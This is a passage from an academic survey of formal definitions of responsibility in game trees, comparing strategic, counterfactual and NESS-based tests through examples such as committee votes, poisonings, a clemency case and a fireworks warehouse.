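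The match means that, in a secret ballot decided with votes to spare, only groups of voters are causally responsible. Baier and colleagues give an example with eleven voters, seven of whom vote against candidate A. If any two of the seven had switched, A would have won by six votes to five, so each pair among the seven is causally responsible. The paper gives each of these seven voters a share of 1/4, which must be a slip, because the shares add up to 1 and seven voters in identical positions have 1/7 each.

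In the roll-call, the test needs information that the actual votes do not supply. Members 2 and 3 have heard the earlier votes, so their strategies include replies to votes that nobody cast. Suppose that member 1 votes for U. Each of the following pairs of strategies then leads to the same unanimous vote:

| How members 2 and 3 would vote | Causally responsible coalitions | Shares of members 1, 2, 3 |
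|---|---|---|
| Both vote for U whatever they hear | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Member 2 copies member 1; member 3 always votes for U | {1}, {2, 3} | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Member 2 always votes for U; member 3 does so only if U already has two votes | {1}, {2} | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

If member 2 copies member 1, a vote against U by member 1 would have led member 2 to vote against it too, and U would have failed. Member 1 is then the only member who is individually causally responsible. If member 3 only joins an existing majority, she has no causal responsibility. The minutes would be identical in all three cases.

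Hidden strategies should sometimes affect who is responsible. Baier and colleagues describe a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee before an assassin poisons it, and the drinker survives. If the assassin would have added the poison anyway, the bodyguard alone is causally responsible for the survival. But the assassin may be a friend of the bodyguard who adds the poison only because he saw the antidote go in and wants to make the bodyguard look important. Then the drinker would have been safe without the antidote, and no single player is causally responsible for the survival. Both verdicts are sensible, although the players make the same moves in both stories.

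Baier and colleagues admit that fixed strategies may look far-fetched, but reply that many scenarios determine them naturally. In a causal model, for example, the equations specify every response. But an investigation into a committee would have to find out what member 2 would have done after hearing a vote against, and she may not know herself.

### One node or the whole information set

An earlier definition, from *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019), needs no assumptions about the other players' strategies. A group is responsible if, at some point in the actual history, it had a strategy that would have avoided the event, and no smaller group within it had such a strategy. This paper, too, divides responsibility using the Shapley value.

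The main example is the death of a king. Leaders N and E may drop 1 and 3 grams of poison into his wine, and afterwards leaders W and S may add 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. Four grams of either substance will kill him, but each gram of one cancels a gram of the other. All four leaders drop their pills, and the king dies from the 4 grams of surplus antidote. No leader alone could have guaranteed his survival. The minimal groups that could have are N with S, E with S, W with S, and N, E and W together. S therefore has a 1/2 share of the responsibility, and the other three have 1/6 each.

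The difficulty is deciding where a strategy for preventing the outcome has to work. Yazdanpanah and colleagues require it to work only from the node that the players actually reached, while Baier and colleagues require it to work from every node in the information set. The difference appears in an old puzzle about a traveller who needs the water in his canteen to cross a desert. Enemy 1 may poison the water. Enemy 2 may then empty the canteen, without knowing whether the water is poisoned. The traveller survives only if both leave the water alone.

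Suppose that enemy 2 empties the canteen. If enemy 1 had left the water alone, enemy 2 could have saved the traveller by doing nothing, so under the 2019 definition enemy 2 alone is responsible. If enemy 1 had poisoned the water, doing nothing would not have saved the traveller, so only the two enemies together are responsible. Baier and colleagues object that enemy 2 does the same thing with the same knowledge in both cases.

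Their own definition of strategic responsibility treats enemy 2 the same in both cases, because leaving the canteen alone is not a safe plan for someone who cannot rule out poison. But it does so by holding the two enemies jointly responsible in both, with a share of 1/2 each. Enemy 1 therefore gets half of the strategic responsibility even when he has left the water alone and enemy 2 has emptied it. Causal responsibility gives the more natural answer here, that enemy 2 alone is responsible, because it holds enemy 1's actual choice fixed.

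Baier and colleagues' other objection is about how simultaneous moves are drawn. If matching pennies is drawn with player 1 at the root, the 2019 definition makes only player 2 responsible for a mismatch, because player 2 could have produced a match with a single action at the node actually reached. Yazdanpanah and colleagues can avoid this because their model allows both players to act at one node, in which case only the pair is responsible. But the verdict then depends on which of two equivalent diagrams is used, which violates Heitzig and Hiller's requirement.

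### Responsibility for seeing to it

In games with perfect information, every information set contains one node, so these disagreements disappear. Shi studies such games and considers individual players instead of coalitions. A player is *counterfactually responsible* for an event if it occurred and, at some node of the play, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. This is the same as strategic responsibility for one-player coalitions.

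Shi thinks that power to prevent is only half of the matter, because a player can also act to make an event certain. Logicians call this "seeing to it that" something is so, and Shi finds fault with both of the existing ways to define it for games with several moves:

- *Strategically seeing to it* means following a strategy, chosen in advance, that guarantees the event. If Montana's Board denies a petition for clemency, the governor never acts, and nobody but the governor can tell what he had planned. Even if he had planned to refuse, Shi argues, he should not be responsible for a plan on which he never acted, since criminal law normally requires a guilty act.
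- *Achievement seeing to it* means making the move that removes the last chance of avoiding the event. A doctor who neglects a patient in mortal danger for six days, and then gives a treatment that is certain to work, sees to the recovery in this sense. But the patient could have died on any of those six days, so the doctor hardly deserves praise for guaranteeing it.

Shi's objection to unobservable plans also applies to causal responsibility, because who is causally responsible in the roll-call depends on votes that nobody cast. Under her own definition, a player is *responsible for seeing to* an event if the player could have guaranteed it at every node of the play and made the move that removed the last chance of avoiding it. Whether the player had this ability depends only on the tree and the path taken, so nobody needs to know what the player had planned.

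The clemency procedure that Shi models comes from a real case. In 1984 a court sentenced Barry Beach to 100 years without parole for murder, and in 2014 his attorney petitioned for clemency.

| What happens | Counterfactually responsible | Responsible for seeing to it |
|---|---|---|
| The Board denies; Beach stays in prison | Nobody | The Board |
| The Board recommends, the governor refuses; Beach stays in prison | The governor | The governor |
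| The Board recommends, the governor grants; Beach goes free | The Board and the governor | Nobody |

When the Board denies the petition, it is not counterfactually responsible for Beach's imprisonment, because the governor could have refused even after a recommendation. But the Board is responsible for seeing to it that Beach stays in prison, because it could guarantee that outcome from the start and its denial removed his last chance of release. When Beach goes free, the Board and the governor are both counterfactually responsible, since either could have stopped the release, but neither is responsible for seeing to it, since neither could have guaranteed it from the start.

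Counterfactual responsibility depends on the order of moves. If the governor decided first, the two bodies would swap places in the table, even though clemency would still require both to consent. A body is counterfactually responsible for the imprisonment if it refuses after the other has agreed, but not if it refuses first. Because Jiang and Naumov consider only counterfactual responsibility, they conclude that nobody is responsible when the first body refuses, whichever body that is.

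Another of their examples shows a more complicated effect of order. A dance team consists of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. Each chooses a red, white or blue costume, and the team is disqualified unless Ann matches at least one of the men. If they choose independently, nobody can guarantee a match. If they choose in the order Ann, Bob, Charles, with each seeing the earlier choices, either man could have matched Ann, so both are responsible for a disqualification. If Ann chooses last, she alone is responsible.

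Some institutions use this effect. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, point to give-way signs and the rule of priority to the right, which order drivers' decisions so that a particular driver is responsible for any accident.

### When nobody is responsible

An event has a responsibility gap (Braham and van Hees call it a void) if it can occur without anyone being responsible for it. Baier and colleagues' responsibility shares leave almost no gaps, because they add up to 1 unless the event could never happen or even all the players together could not have ruled it out. But they do this by spreading responsibility over coalitions, and gaps become common if responsibility must belong to an individual.

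Shi proves that when an event occurs in a two-player game with perfect information, at least one player is responsible for it under one of her two notions, provided that the event was not certain from the start. Exactly one move on the play removed the last chance of avoiding the event. If the player who made that move could have guaranteed the event at every node, she is responsible for seeing to it. If there was a node where she could not have guaranteed it, the other player could have prevented it from there, because at any node of such a game either one player can guarantee the event or the other can prevent it. The other player is therefore counterfactually responsible.

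With three players, a responsibility gap can appear, and in Beach's case it nearly did. In December 2014 a bill came before Montana's House of Representatives that would let the governor grant clemency whatever the Board decided. Shi adds the legislature as a player who moves first. If it rejects the bill and the Board then denies the petition, nobody is responsible in either sense for Beach's imprisonment. The legislature could not have guaranteed his release, since the governor might have refused even with the new power. The Board no longer counts as seeing to it, because at the start of this longer game it could not guarantee that Beach would stay in prison. Yet once the bill is rejected, the Board faces the same choice, with the same consequences, as in the two-player game, so it is odd that the legislature's vote should relieve it of responsibility. In fact, the House approved the bill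 in January 2015, and the governor granted clemency that November.

Someone may still be responsible for the gap itself. The legislature could have prevented it by passing the bill, since the governor would then have decided alone and been responsible for a refusal. The Board could have prevented it by recommending clemency. Shi builds a hierarchy from this idea. The first-order gap consists of the outcomes in which the event occurs and nobody is responsible for it. The second-order gap consists of the first-order gap outcomes in which nobody is responsible for the first-order gap, and so on. Shi can construct a game with a gap of any given order, but each increase in order removes at least one outcome, so a game with *N* outcomes has no gap of order *N* − 1 or higher.

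In the roll-call, no member can guarantee at the start that U will pass, so nobody is ever responsible for seeing to it that U passes, and members can only be counterfactually responsible. If member 1 casts the only vote against U, members 2 and 3 are both responsible, since either could have stopped it. If member 2 casts the only vote against, member 3 is responsible. The gap outcomes are exactly those in which members 1 and 2 both vote for U, because then nobody is responsible, whatever member 3 does.

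Member 1 could have prevented the gap by voting against, because U could then have passed only with the votes of the other two members, each of whom could have stopped it. Member 2 could also have prevented the gap, by leaving the decision to member 3. Member 3 could not, since the gap was already certain when her turn came. Members 1 and 2 are therefore responsible for the gap, and there is no second-order gap. With eight outcomes, Shi's theorem guarantees only that the hierarchy ends by order 7. Jiang and Naumov prove that no gap of order *n* exists in games where *n* players each move once, in a fixed order and knowing all earlier moves. This lowers the bound to 3 for the committee.

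The meaning of high-order responsibility is less clear. Jiang and Naumov describe three factories, A, B and C, that decide in turn whether to dump 20 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, where 15 kilograms will kill the fish. If A dumps, the fish die whatever B and C do. But A is not counterfactually responsible, even if B and C dump nothing, because B or C might have killed the fish if A had held back. A is responsible only at the third order, for failing to prevent a situation in which nobody is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. This is a strange description of A's responsibility when A alone poisoned the river. Under the but-for test, A is the cause when it alone dumps. Under Shi's definition, A is responsible for seeing to the death of the fish, since it could guarantee their death from the start and its dumping removed their last chance of survival.

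Jiang and Naumov prefer higher-order responsibility to group responsibility because it can single out an individual. If A does not dump, and B and then C do, the smallest group that could have saved the fish is B and C together, but only B is responsible at the second order. Higher-order responsibility does not always single out one person, since members 1 and 2 in the roll-call are equally responsible for the gap and can each blame the other. Singling out B also means that C is not responsible at any order, although C dumped enough to kill the fish.

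Avoiding gaps altogether can require giving some player the power to decide the result alone. Naumov and Tao call a player a dictator at a node if she could, from there, guarantee either of two possible results. They prove that in games with perfect information and only two results, counterfactual responsibility leaves no gap for either result exactly when every play passes through a node with a dictator. They call this an "elected dictatorship" because the dictator may be a different person on different plays. Member 3 of the committee is a dictator when the first two votes differ. No member is ever a dictator on the plays where those votes agree, and those are the plays with gaps. The theorem does not extend to games with three possible results. In their counterexample, one player can rule out any particular result, but no player can force whichever result she chooses.

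Finding the gaps is easy when the whole tree is drawn out. But a tree for *n* yes-or-no votes has 2ⁿ end points, so large committees have to describe their rule with a formula instead. Jiang and Naumov prove that, under the standard assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient general method can check such a formula for gaps. They also show that the task becomes harder with each further order of gap.

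### Gaps when moves are hidden

Shi leaves games with imperfect information for later work, because the step that the two-player theorem depends on fails in them. In matching pennies, neither player can guarantee a match or a mismatch. So if the coins differ, no individual is responsible, even though there are only two players.

Naumov and Tao define a notion of *epistemic responsibility* for these games. To be responsible, a player must have had a way to prevent the outcome and known what it was. Suppose Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. He could have picked the other straw, but it would be unreasonable to hold him responsible for not doing so. The definition also covers games without perfect recall, such as their single-agent game. If the agent knows that her confusion will end in time for her to prevent the outcome, whatever she does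 until then, she already knows how to prevent it.

When some moves are hidden, the exact match between gaps and dictators no longer holds. A procedure has no gap if every play passes through a node where someone knows how to guarantee either result, but some procedures without gaps fail this condition. Every procedure without gaps meets a weaker condition: on every play, there is a node where someone can guarantee either result and knows how to guarantee at least one of them. Some procedures with gaps meet it too. Suppose the straws decide an election between Alice and Bob, and Bob may also withdraw. He knows how to lose, and one of the straws would make him win, so he meets the weaker condition. But if he picks the losing straw, nobody is responsible for his defeat, because nobody knew how to guarantee his victory.

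*Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) adds chance to power and knowledge. It presents a logic that can express several kinds of group responsibility for risks, and an efficient procedure for checking the logic's statements against a model.

Shi's result that gaps vanish at a high enough order also fails when moves are hidden. In the committee's secret ballot, no member knows a way to make U fail, since the other two may both vote for it. Nobody is individually responsible in any of the four outcomes in which U passes, so the first-order gap includes all four. Preventing the gap would mean preventing U from passing, which no member could do alone, so the gap remains the same at every order.

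## The NESS test applied to decisions in a game tree

Tests based on individual power hold nobody responsible when the committee passes U by secret ballot, yet U passes only because people vote for it. The NESS test can account for this, but Wright stated it for "conditions", so applying it to a game requires saying what the conditions are. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees 2009) uses games in which everyone picks a strategy once, and treats each player's whole strategy as one condition. Beckers points out that such games amount to a single equation leading from the players' choices to the outcome, and that game trees might also represent indirect causes.

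Heitzig and Hiller use a single decision as the condition in the NESS test, where a decision is an action together with the information set at which the player took it. Their definition is only a sketch at the end of the appendix to their 2020 paper. They prefer to measure how much a choice raises the probability of harm, because they want degrees of responsibility and want to cover outcomes that depend on chance. They leave a comparison with the NESS variant to later work.

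*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) repeats an objection by the philosopher David Lewis to the view that raising an outcome's probability is enough to cause it. Someone plants bombs on two aeroplanes, and each bomb may or may not explode. Bomb A explodes, bomb B doesn't, and a newspaper runs the headline "Airline Bomb Disaster". Planting bomb B made that headline more likely but did not cause it.

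### From decisions to causes

Let *E* be the event and *v* the outcome in *E* that actually occurred. Heitzig and Hiller's definition then has six steps.

1. List the decisions that the players took on the way to *v*. Call this set *D*(*v*).
2. For any set *D* of decisions, collect every outcome whose path contains all of them. Call this set of outcomes *V*(*D*).
3. A subset *D* of *D*(*v*) is *sufficient* if every outcome in *V*(*D*) lies in *E*.
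4. A decision *d* in *D* is *necessary for the sufficiency of D* if *D* is sufficient but *D* without *d* is not.
5. A decision is a *NESS-cause* of *E* if it is necessary for the sufficiency of at least one subset of *D*(*v*).
6. A group is *NESS-responsible* for *E* if one of its members took a decision that was a NESS-cause.

In the gun case with the uninformed shooter, *D*(*v*) contains two decisions, "load" and "shoot". Loading alone is not sufficient, because the shooter might have held fire. Shooting alone is not sufficient either, because the shooter makes the same decision whether the gun is loaded or not, and one of the two outcomes that contain it leaves the victim alive. Only the pair guarantees the death, and it stops doing so if we remove either decision. Both are therefore NESS-causes, and the test agrees with the but-for test here. (A shooter who knew that the gun was loaded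 would have made a different decision, with consequences for the loader.)

Step 3 defines "sufficient", a definition Halpern found missing from the NESS test. It also makes his notion of strong sufficiency unnecessary, because in a tree an extra decision can only remove outcomes from *V*(*D*), so a sufficient set stays sufficient when decisions are added.

The definition does not solve the problem of preemption, however. Suppose that Paula decides whether to poison the tea, Victoria whether to drink it and Sharon whether to shoot Victoria, and that none of them knows what the others have done. Victoria dies in every outcome in which Paula poisons the tea and Victoria drinks it, and neither decision is sufficient alone. The definition therefore counts the poisoning as a cause of the death even if Sharon's bullet kills Victoria first. A modeller could narrow the event to "Victoria dies of a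 gunshot", which would leave Sharon's shot as the only cause, but would already have to know what killed Victoria to choose that event.

### The secret ballot, subset by subset

Three decisions lead to the unanimous result, so there are eight subsets to check.

| Decisions held fixed | Compatible outcomes | Compatible outcomes in which U fails | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | No |
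| 1 votes for U | 4 | 1 | No |
| 2 votes for U | 4 | 1 | No |
| 3 votes for U | 4 | 1 | No |
| 1 and 2 vote for U | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 vote for U | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 vote for U | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| All three vote for U | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Any two votes are sufficient, so no vote is necessary for the sufficiency of the full set, and none is a but-for cause. But each vote is necessary for the sufficiency of any pair that contains it, so all three are NESS-causes, as they were under Wright's version. Braham and van Hees reach the same result for the three walkers who lift the tree off the jogger.

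If member 3 votes against U and the other two vote for it, the only sufficient sets are the votes of members 1 and 2 and the votes of all three. Member 3's vote is not necessary for either set to be sufficient, so it is not a cause. This result is more sensible than the one under strategic responsibility, which gives the dissenter a third of the responsibility for a proposal she opposed.

Braham and van Hees distinguish a weak and a strong NESS test. The weak test requires only that the suspected cause be necessary for the sufficiency of the set, while the strong test requires this of every element in the set. Heitzig and Hiller use the weak test, but in a game tree both give the same causes. Suppose that *d* is necessary for the sufficiency of *D*. We can remove other decisions from *D* one at a time until removing any more would make the set insufficient. The remaining set still contains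 *d* and is minimal, because *D* without *d* is insufficient and so is every subset of it. So *d* also passes the strong test. *AUDITA* uses the same link between causes and minimal sufficient sets in its proof about monotone models. The choice between the tests does matter for measuring how much each person contributed, and Braham and van Hees favour the weak test for that purpose.

Under step 6, one member's decision is enough to make a whole group responsible. When member 3 casts the only vote against U, the group of members 1 and 3 is responsible for U's passing because member 1 belongs to it. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, by Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, uses a stricter rule, under which a group is causally responsible only if all its members contributed to the same minimal chain of causes. In the paper's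 example, a candidate needs six of ten votes and gets seven. Any six of these seven voters are causally responsible as a group, but all seven together are not, because one vote is always superfluous. Under Heitzig and Hiller's rule, the seven are responsible together, and so is the whole electorate, including the three who voted the other way.

### Decisions to do nothing

Karimian and colleagues also use a different notion of sufficiency. To test whether some of the simultaneous moves are enough for an effect, they replace all the others with a "wait" move that has no effect. Heitzig and Hiller leave the other players free to do anything the tree allows. The two methods give different results if someone could have stepped in to prevent the harm.

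In one of Karimian and colleagues' examples, two killers each put half a lethal dose of poison in a drink, a waiter serves it, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing. They find the killers, as a pair, and the waiter causally responsible, but not the guard, because on their view doing nothing is never an actual cause. Suppose that each of the four moves only once, without seeing the others' moves, and that only the waiter can serve the drink. Under Heitzig and Hiller's definition, the guard's decision is then a cause like the other three. Without it, the other three decisions do not guarantee the result, because the guard might still intervene.

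If omissions count as causes, the test's results depend heavily on whom the modeller includes in the tree. Braham and van Hees discuss an example from Helen Beebee in which someone promises to water another person's plant but does not, and the plant dies. If the Queen of England were a player who could also have watered the plant, her failure to do so would be a cause by the same reasoning. Braham and van Hees avoid this result by leaving her out of the game. That seems reasonable, but it means the modeller must judge whose conduct is relevant before applying the test.

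### The decision that made the event certain

Heitzig and Hiller define a much simpler test, strict causation, as a benchmark for their own measures. Under this test, a group is responsible if one of its members moved from a node where the event was still avoidable to a node from which every outcome lies in the event. This is the same idea as the "achievement" sense of seeing to it that something happens. At most one decision on any path can meet the condition, since an event that has become certain stays certain.

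In the gun case, the benchmark identifies only the shooter's decision, because the victim could still have survived until the shooter pulled the trigger, and it assigns the loader no responsibility. Many people would find this hard to accept, since the shooter did not know whether the gun was loaded and the death required both acts.

When all three members vote for U in the secret ballot, the benchmark assigns responsibility only to the member the tree puts second. Because the ballot is secret, that order reflects only how someone drew the tree. If the order is 1, 2, 3, U can still fail after member 1 votes for it, but once member 2 also votes for it, U passes whatever member 3 does, so member 2 alone is responsible. If the order were 2, 3, 1, member 3 would be responsible instead.

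Heitzig and Hiller instead draw the group of voters they are assessing as moving first, and represent everyone else's votes by ambiguity nodes. In such a tree, a single voter can never make U certain, but two of the three can. Heitzig and Hiller therefore report that, under the benchmark, no single walker in the jogger case is responsible but each pair is. So under the same definition, member 2 is responsible in one tree, while in another each pair is responsible but no individual is, although both trees describe the same vote.

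The NESS definition avoids this difficulty. It depends only on which decisions lead to which outcomes, and changing the order in which a tree shows hidden moves does not affect that. The causes therefore stay the same, which meets Heitzig and Hiller's requirement that the drawing order of simultaneous moves should make no difference.

### Why someone is always a cause

Heitzig and Hiller write that their NESS variant "probably" leaves no responsibility voids in trees without chance or ambiguity nodes, but they give no proof. Their guess is correct if the event is avoidable, meaning that at least one outcome lies outside it, and no path passes through the same information set twice. The proof has three steps.

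1. *The full set of decisions is sufficient.* Suppose that some other outcome *w* also contains every decision in *D*(*v*). The paths to *v* and *w* separate at some node, and this must be a player's node, because the tree has no others. Say that it belongs to information set *y*, that the path to *v* continues with action *a*, and that the path to *w* continues with a different action. The decision (*y*, *a*) is in *D*(*v*), so by assumption it is also on the path to *w*. That path must then pass through *y* a second time, at another node, and continue with *a* there. The second condition rules this out. So *v* is the only outcome that contains all the decisions in *D*(*v*), and *v* lies in *E*.
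2. *The empty set is not sufficient.* Every outcome is compatible with it, and at least one outcome lies outside *E*.
3. *Some decision is a NESS-cause.* Remove the decisions in *D*(*v*) one at a time until none is left. The set is sufficient at the start and insufficient at the end, so at some point the removal of a single decision makes it insufficient. That decision was necessary for the sufficiency of the set from which we removed it.

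The player who took this decision is individually responsible. This is more than Heitzig and Hiller's condition requires, since the condition would be met even if only some larger group were responsible.

Heitzig and Hiller's definition of a tree doesn't enforce the condition on information sets, so the condition is easy to overlook. Game theorists often illustrate a breach of it with an absent-minded driver. Her road has two exits that look the same, and at the second she can't remember whether she has passed the first. Both exits belong to one information set, where she can turn off or drive on. Suppose the first exit leads to a collapsed bridge and the second leads home, and she turns off at the first and crashes.

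Her only decision was "turn off". But the path on which she drives past the first exit and turns off at the second also contains that decision, and it takes her home. Her decision is therefore not sufficient for the crash, and neither is the empty set. The crash has no NESS-cause, although she could have avoided it and nobody else was involved. Perfect recall excludes such cases, but the proof requires only that a player never return to an information set she has already passed through. She may still forget what she did earlier.

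The proof also shows that, under the same two conditions, the decision that made the event certain is always a NESS-cause. The set of all decisions up to and including that one is sufficient for the event because, by the reasoning in step 1, only outcomes that follow the node that the last decision led to contain the whole set, and all of them lie in the event. Without the last decision, the set is no longer sufficient, because it is also compatible with every outcome that could still have followed from the node where the player made that decision, and some of those lie outside the event. So the NESS test keeps the decision that the benchmark selects and can add others, such as loading the gun.

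### Splitting one player's choice in two

Heitzig and Hiller also guess that the NESS variant satisfies a condition they call independence of nested decisions. Suppose a player makes two decisions, one directly after the other, and knows exactly where she is in the tree both times. The condition requires that merging them into one does not change anyone's responsibility. For example, someone who first decides whether to turn left or right, and then whether to stop at 45 or 90 degrees, could just as well choose among four turns at once.

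Their definition does not satisfy this condition, as a two-player game shows. A warehouse manager, *i*, either accepts a load of fireworks (*a*) or refuses it (*b*). If she accepts it, she then stores it either beside the boiler (*a*′) or in a vault (*b*′). An electrician, *j*, who does not know what the manager has done, then installs either faulty wiring (*x*) or sound wiring (*y*). Fireworks beside the boiler catch fire whatever the electrician does, while fireworks in the vault catch fire only if the wiring is faulty. If the manager refuses the load, there is no fire.

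The tree has six outcomes: *aa*′*x*, *aa*′*y*, *ab*′*x*, *ab*′*y*, *bx* and *by*. The event "there is a fire" is {*aa*′*x*, *aa*′*y*, *ab*′*x*}. In the actual play, *aa*′*x*, the manager accepts the fireworks and puts them beside the boiler, and the electrician installs faulty wiring. The subsets below keep the manager's two decisions separate.

| Decisions held fixed | Compatible outcomes | Sufficient? |
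|---|---|---|
| None | all six | No |
| *a* | *aa*′*x*, *aa*′*y*, *ab*′*x*, *ab*′*y* | No |
| *a*′ | *aa*′*x*, *aa*′*y* | Yes |
| *x* | *aa*′*x*, *ab*′*x*, *bx* | No |
| *a* and *a*′ | *aa*′*x*, *aa*′*y* | Yes |
| *a* and *x* | *aa*′*x*, *ab*′*x* | Yes |
| *a*′ and *x* | *aa*′*x* | Yes |
| *a*, *a*′ and *x* | *aa*′*x* | Yes |

The set {*a*, *x*} is sufficient, because accepted fireworks and faulty wiring lead to a fire wherever the manager stores the load. Without *x*, only {*a*} is left, which is not sufficient. The faulty wiring is therefore a NESS-cause, and the electrician is responsible.

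In a modified version of the game, the manager chooses once among three actions: accept the load and put it beside the boiler (*aa*′), accept it and put it in the vault (*ab*′), or refuse it (*b*). The outcomes, the event and what the electrician knows stay the same, but the actual play now contains only two decisions.

| Decisions held fixed | Compatible outcomes | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| None | all six | No |
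| *aa*′ | *aa*′*x*, *aa*′*y* | Yes |
| *x* | *aa*′*x*, *ab*′*x*, *bx* | No |
| *aa*′ and *x* | *aa*′*x* | Yes |

The only sufficient set that contains *x* is {*aa*′, *x*}, and it stays sufficient without *x*. So the wiring is no longer a cause and the electrician is no longer responsible, although nobody has acted differently.

The verdict changes because the merged tree has no separate decision for the manager's accepting the fireworks. In the original tree, that decision formed a sufficient set with the faulty wiring. In the merged tree, any set that includes the manager's choice also includes where she put the load, which is enough for a fire by itself.

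Merging one player's decisions *a* and *a*′ into a single decision *aa*′ can remove other players from the list of causes but never add any. Any set of decisions in the merged tree has a counterpart in the original tree, with *a* and *a*′ in place of *aa*′, and both sets are compatible with the same outcomes. If another player's decision is necessary for the merged set to be sufficient, it is also necessary for the counterpart to be sufficient. Dividing one player's choice into more decisions can therefore increase the number of other players who count as causes.

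Heitzig and Hiller themselves have doubts about the condition. Someone who hesitates to help a heart-attack victim and then decides to walk on has arguably failed twice, and merging the two decisions would hide this. But this argument concerns the player who makes both decisions. It is no reason for the electrician's responsibility to depend on whether the manager decided in one step or two.

One way to avoid the problem is to return to whole strategies. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, hold a player responsible if she belongs to a coalition whose strategies together guarantee the outcome, while the other members' strategies alone do not. The manager's strategy of accepting the load and putting it beside the boiler guarantees a fire by itself, whether she carries it out in one step or two, so the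 electrician is responsible in neither tree. But this kind of test cannot identify which of the manager's two decisions caused the fire, and it brings back the hidden plans that Shi wanted to keep out of judgements of responsibility.

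## How what players know changes who counts as a cause

A decision in Heitzig and Hiller's sense includes its information set, so what a player knows about the past is part of her decision. In the secret ballot, "member 3 votes for U" is compatible with all four combinations of earlier votes. In the roll-call, member 3 votes for U after hearing two votes for it, so only one combination of earlier votes is compatible with her decision. Holding that decision fixed therefore also fixes the votes of members 1 and 2.

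If specifying a later decision also specifies the earlier ones, the NESS test can no longer leave those earlier decisions open, and this affects which decisions count as causes.

### When everyone knows every earlier move

The effect is strongest in games with perfect information and no chance or ambiguity nodes. If the event was avoidable at the start of such a game, its only NESS-causes are the decision that made it certain and every later decision on the path. Heitzig and Hiller do not state this result, but it follows from their definition in four steps. In these steps, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the decisions on the path, in order, and *dₘ* is the one that made the event certain.

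1. Every information set is a single node, and only one path leads to it. An outcome compatible with a decision is therefore compatible with all the decisions before it, so a set of decisions is compatible with exactly the outcomes that can follow its last member.
2. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when its last member is *dₘ* or a later decision.
3. The decision *dₘ* and each later one are sufficient alone. The empty set is not sufficient, so each of them is a NESS-cause.
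4. Any sufficient set that contains an earlier decision also contains *dₘ* or a later one. It stays sufficient without the earlier decision, which is therefore never necessary.

When all three members vote for U in the roll-call, member 2's vote makes the result certain. Members 2 and 3 are therefore causes and member 1 is not, although all three are causes in the secret ballot. Yet member 2's vote makes the result certain only because member 1 has already voted for U.

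The gun case also changes if the shooter knows that the gun is loaded. Her decision is then "shoot the loaded gun", which guarantees the death by itself, so the loader is no longer a cause. The shooter is a cause whether or not she knows, so her knowledge changes only the loader's status, even though we usually think of ignorance as a possible excuse for the person who is ignorant.

One possible defence of this verdict, that someone who knowingly fires a loaded gun takes over responsibility from the person who loaded it, combines two questions that Wright separates: first, whether conduct contributed to an injury, and later, whether other causes reduce or remove liability for it. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) adopt the same separation in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*. On their view, the shooter's knowledge might relieve the loader of liability,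 but the loading would still be a cause.

The defence also doesn't explain why later decisions count as causes. Suppose members 1 and 2 vote for U and member 3, having heard them, votes against. Her decision is compatible only with U passing, so her vote against U is a NESS-cause of its passing. Similarly, if the first of Jiang and Naumov's three factories poisons the river and the other two see this and dump nothing, their decisions not to dump are causes of the fish's death.

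Such decisions are sufficient only as evidence. If we know that someone voted against U after hearing two votes for it, we can deduce that U passed, but the vote against U did not help to pass it. Wright's requirement of causal sufficiency would exclude such cases, as it excludes the flagpole's shadow, but the definition for game trees does not include this requirement.

A small change in what one member hears can also change whether another member counts as a cause. Suppose member 3 leaves the room before the roll-call and votes without having heard either colleague. The votes of members 1 and 3 are now jointly sufficient, since U passes whatever member 2 does, and neither vote is sufficient alone. Member 1 is therefore a cause again, even though all three members voted as before.

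### Two other ways to define a sufficient set

Halpern found that the NESS test leaves "sufficient" undefined. In a game tree, the word has at least three possible definitions, which differ in which outcomes are compatible with a set of decisions. Under the original definition, an outcome is compatible if its path contains every decision in the set. Two alternatives change only this condition.

- The *partial-plan reading* treats a decision as an instruction: whenever play reaches information set *y*, take action *a*. An outcome is compatible if its path never breaks the instruction. Paths that avoid *y* altogether therefore stay open.
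- The *action-type reading* ignores where a player acted. "The shooter shoots" covers shooting a loaded gun and shooting an unloaded one, so an outcome is compatible if the player performs that act anywhere on its path.

Both alternatives have precedents. Heitzig and Hiller use the idea behind the partial-plan reading when they list the outcomes possible under a group's strategy. Baier and colleagues use the idea behind the action-type reading when they turn a causal model into a game, because "*X* = *x*" stands for all the plays on which the player for *X* chooses *x*, regardless of the node.

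All three readings agree if every player moves exactly once on every path and knows nothing about the earlier moves. Each player then has a single information set, and every path passes through it. The verdicts for the secret ballot and the uninformed shooter therefore stay the same under all three.

### Three cases with perfect information

Each of the following cases has two players, and the second sees what the first has done.

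- *The loader and the shooter.* The loader loads the gun. The shooter sees this and kills the victim.
- *The painter and the shooter.* A painter can paint a wall red or leave it white, and paints it red. A shooter, whose gun is loaded in any case, sees the wall and kills the victim. The paint has no effect on the gun or the victim.
- *The two throwers.* Someone throws a stone and breaks a window. A second person sees the broken window and throws a stone at it too. The second stone would have broken the window if it had still been whole.

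The table compares the verdict most people would probably expect with the result of applying each definition. These results are worked out from the definitions, not taken from a published comparison.

| Case | Expected causes | Original reading | Partial-plan reading | Action-type reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loader and shooter | Both | Shooter only | Both | Both |
| Painter and shooter | Shooter only | Shooter only | Both | Shooter only |
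| Two throwers | First thrower only | Both | First thrower only | Both |

No reading gives the expected verdict in all three cases. The original reading is right only in the painter case, and each of the others is wrong in one case.

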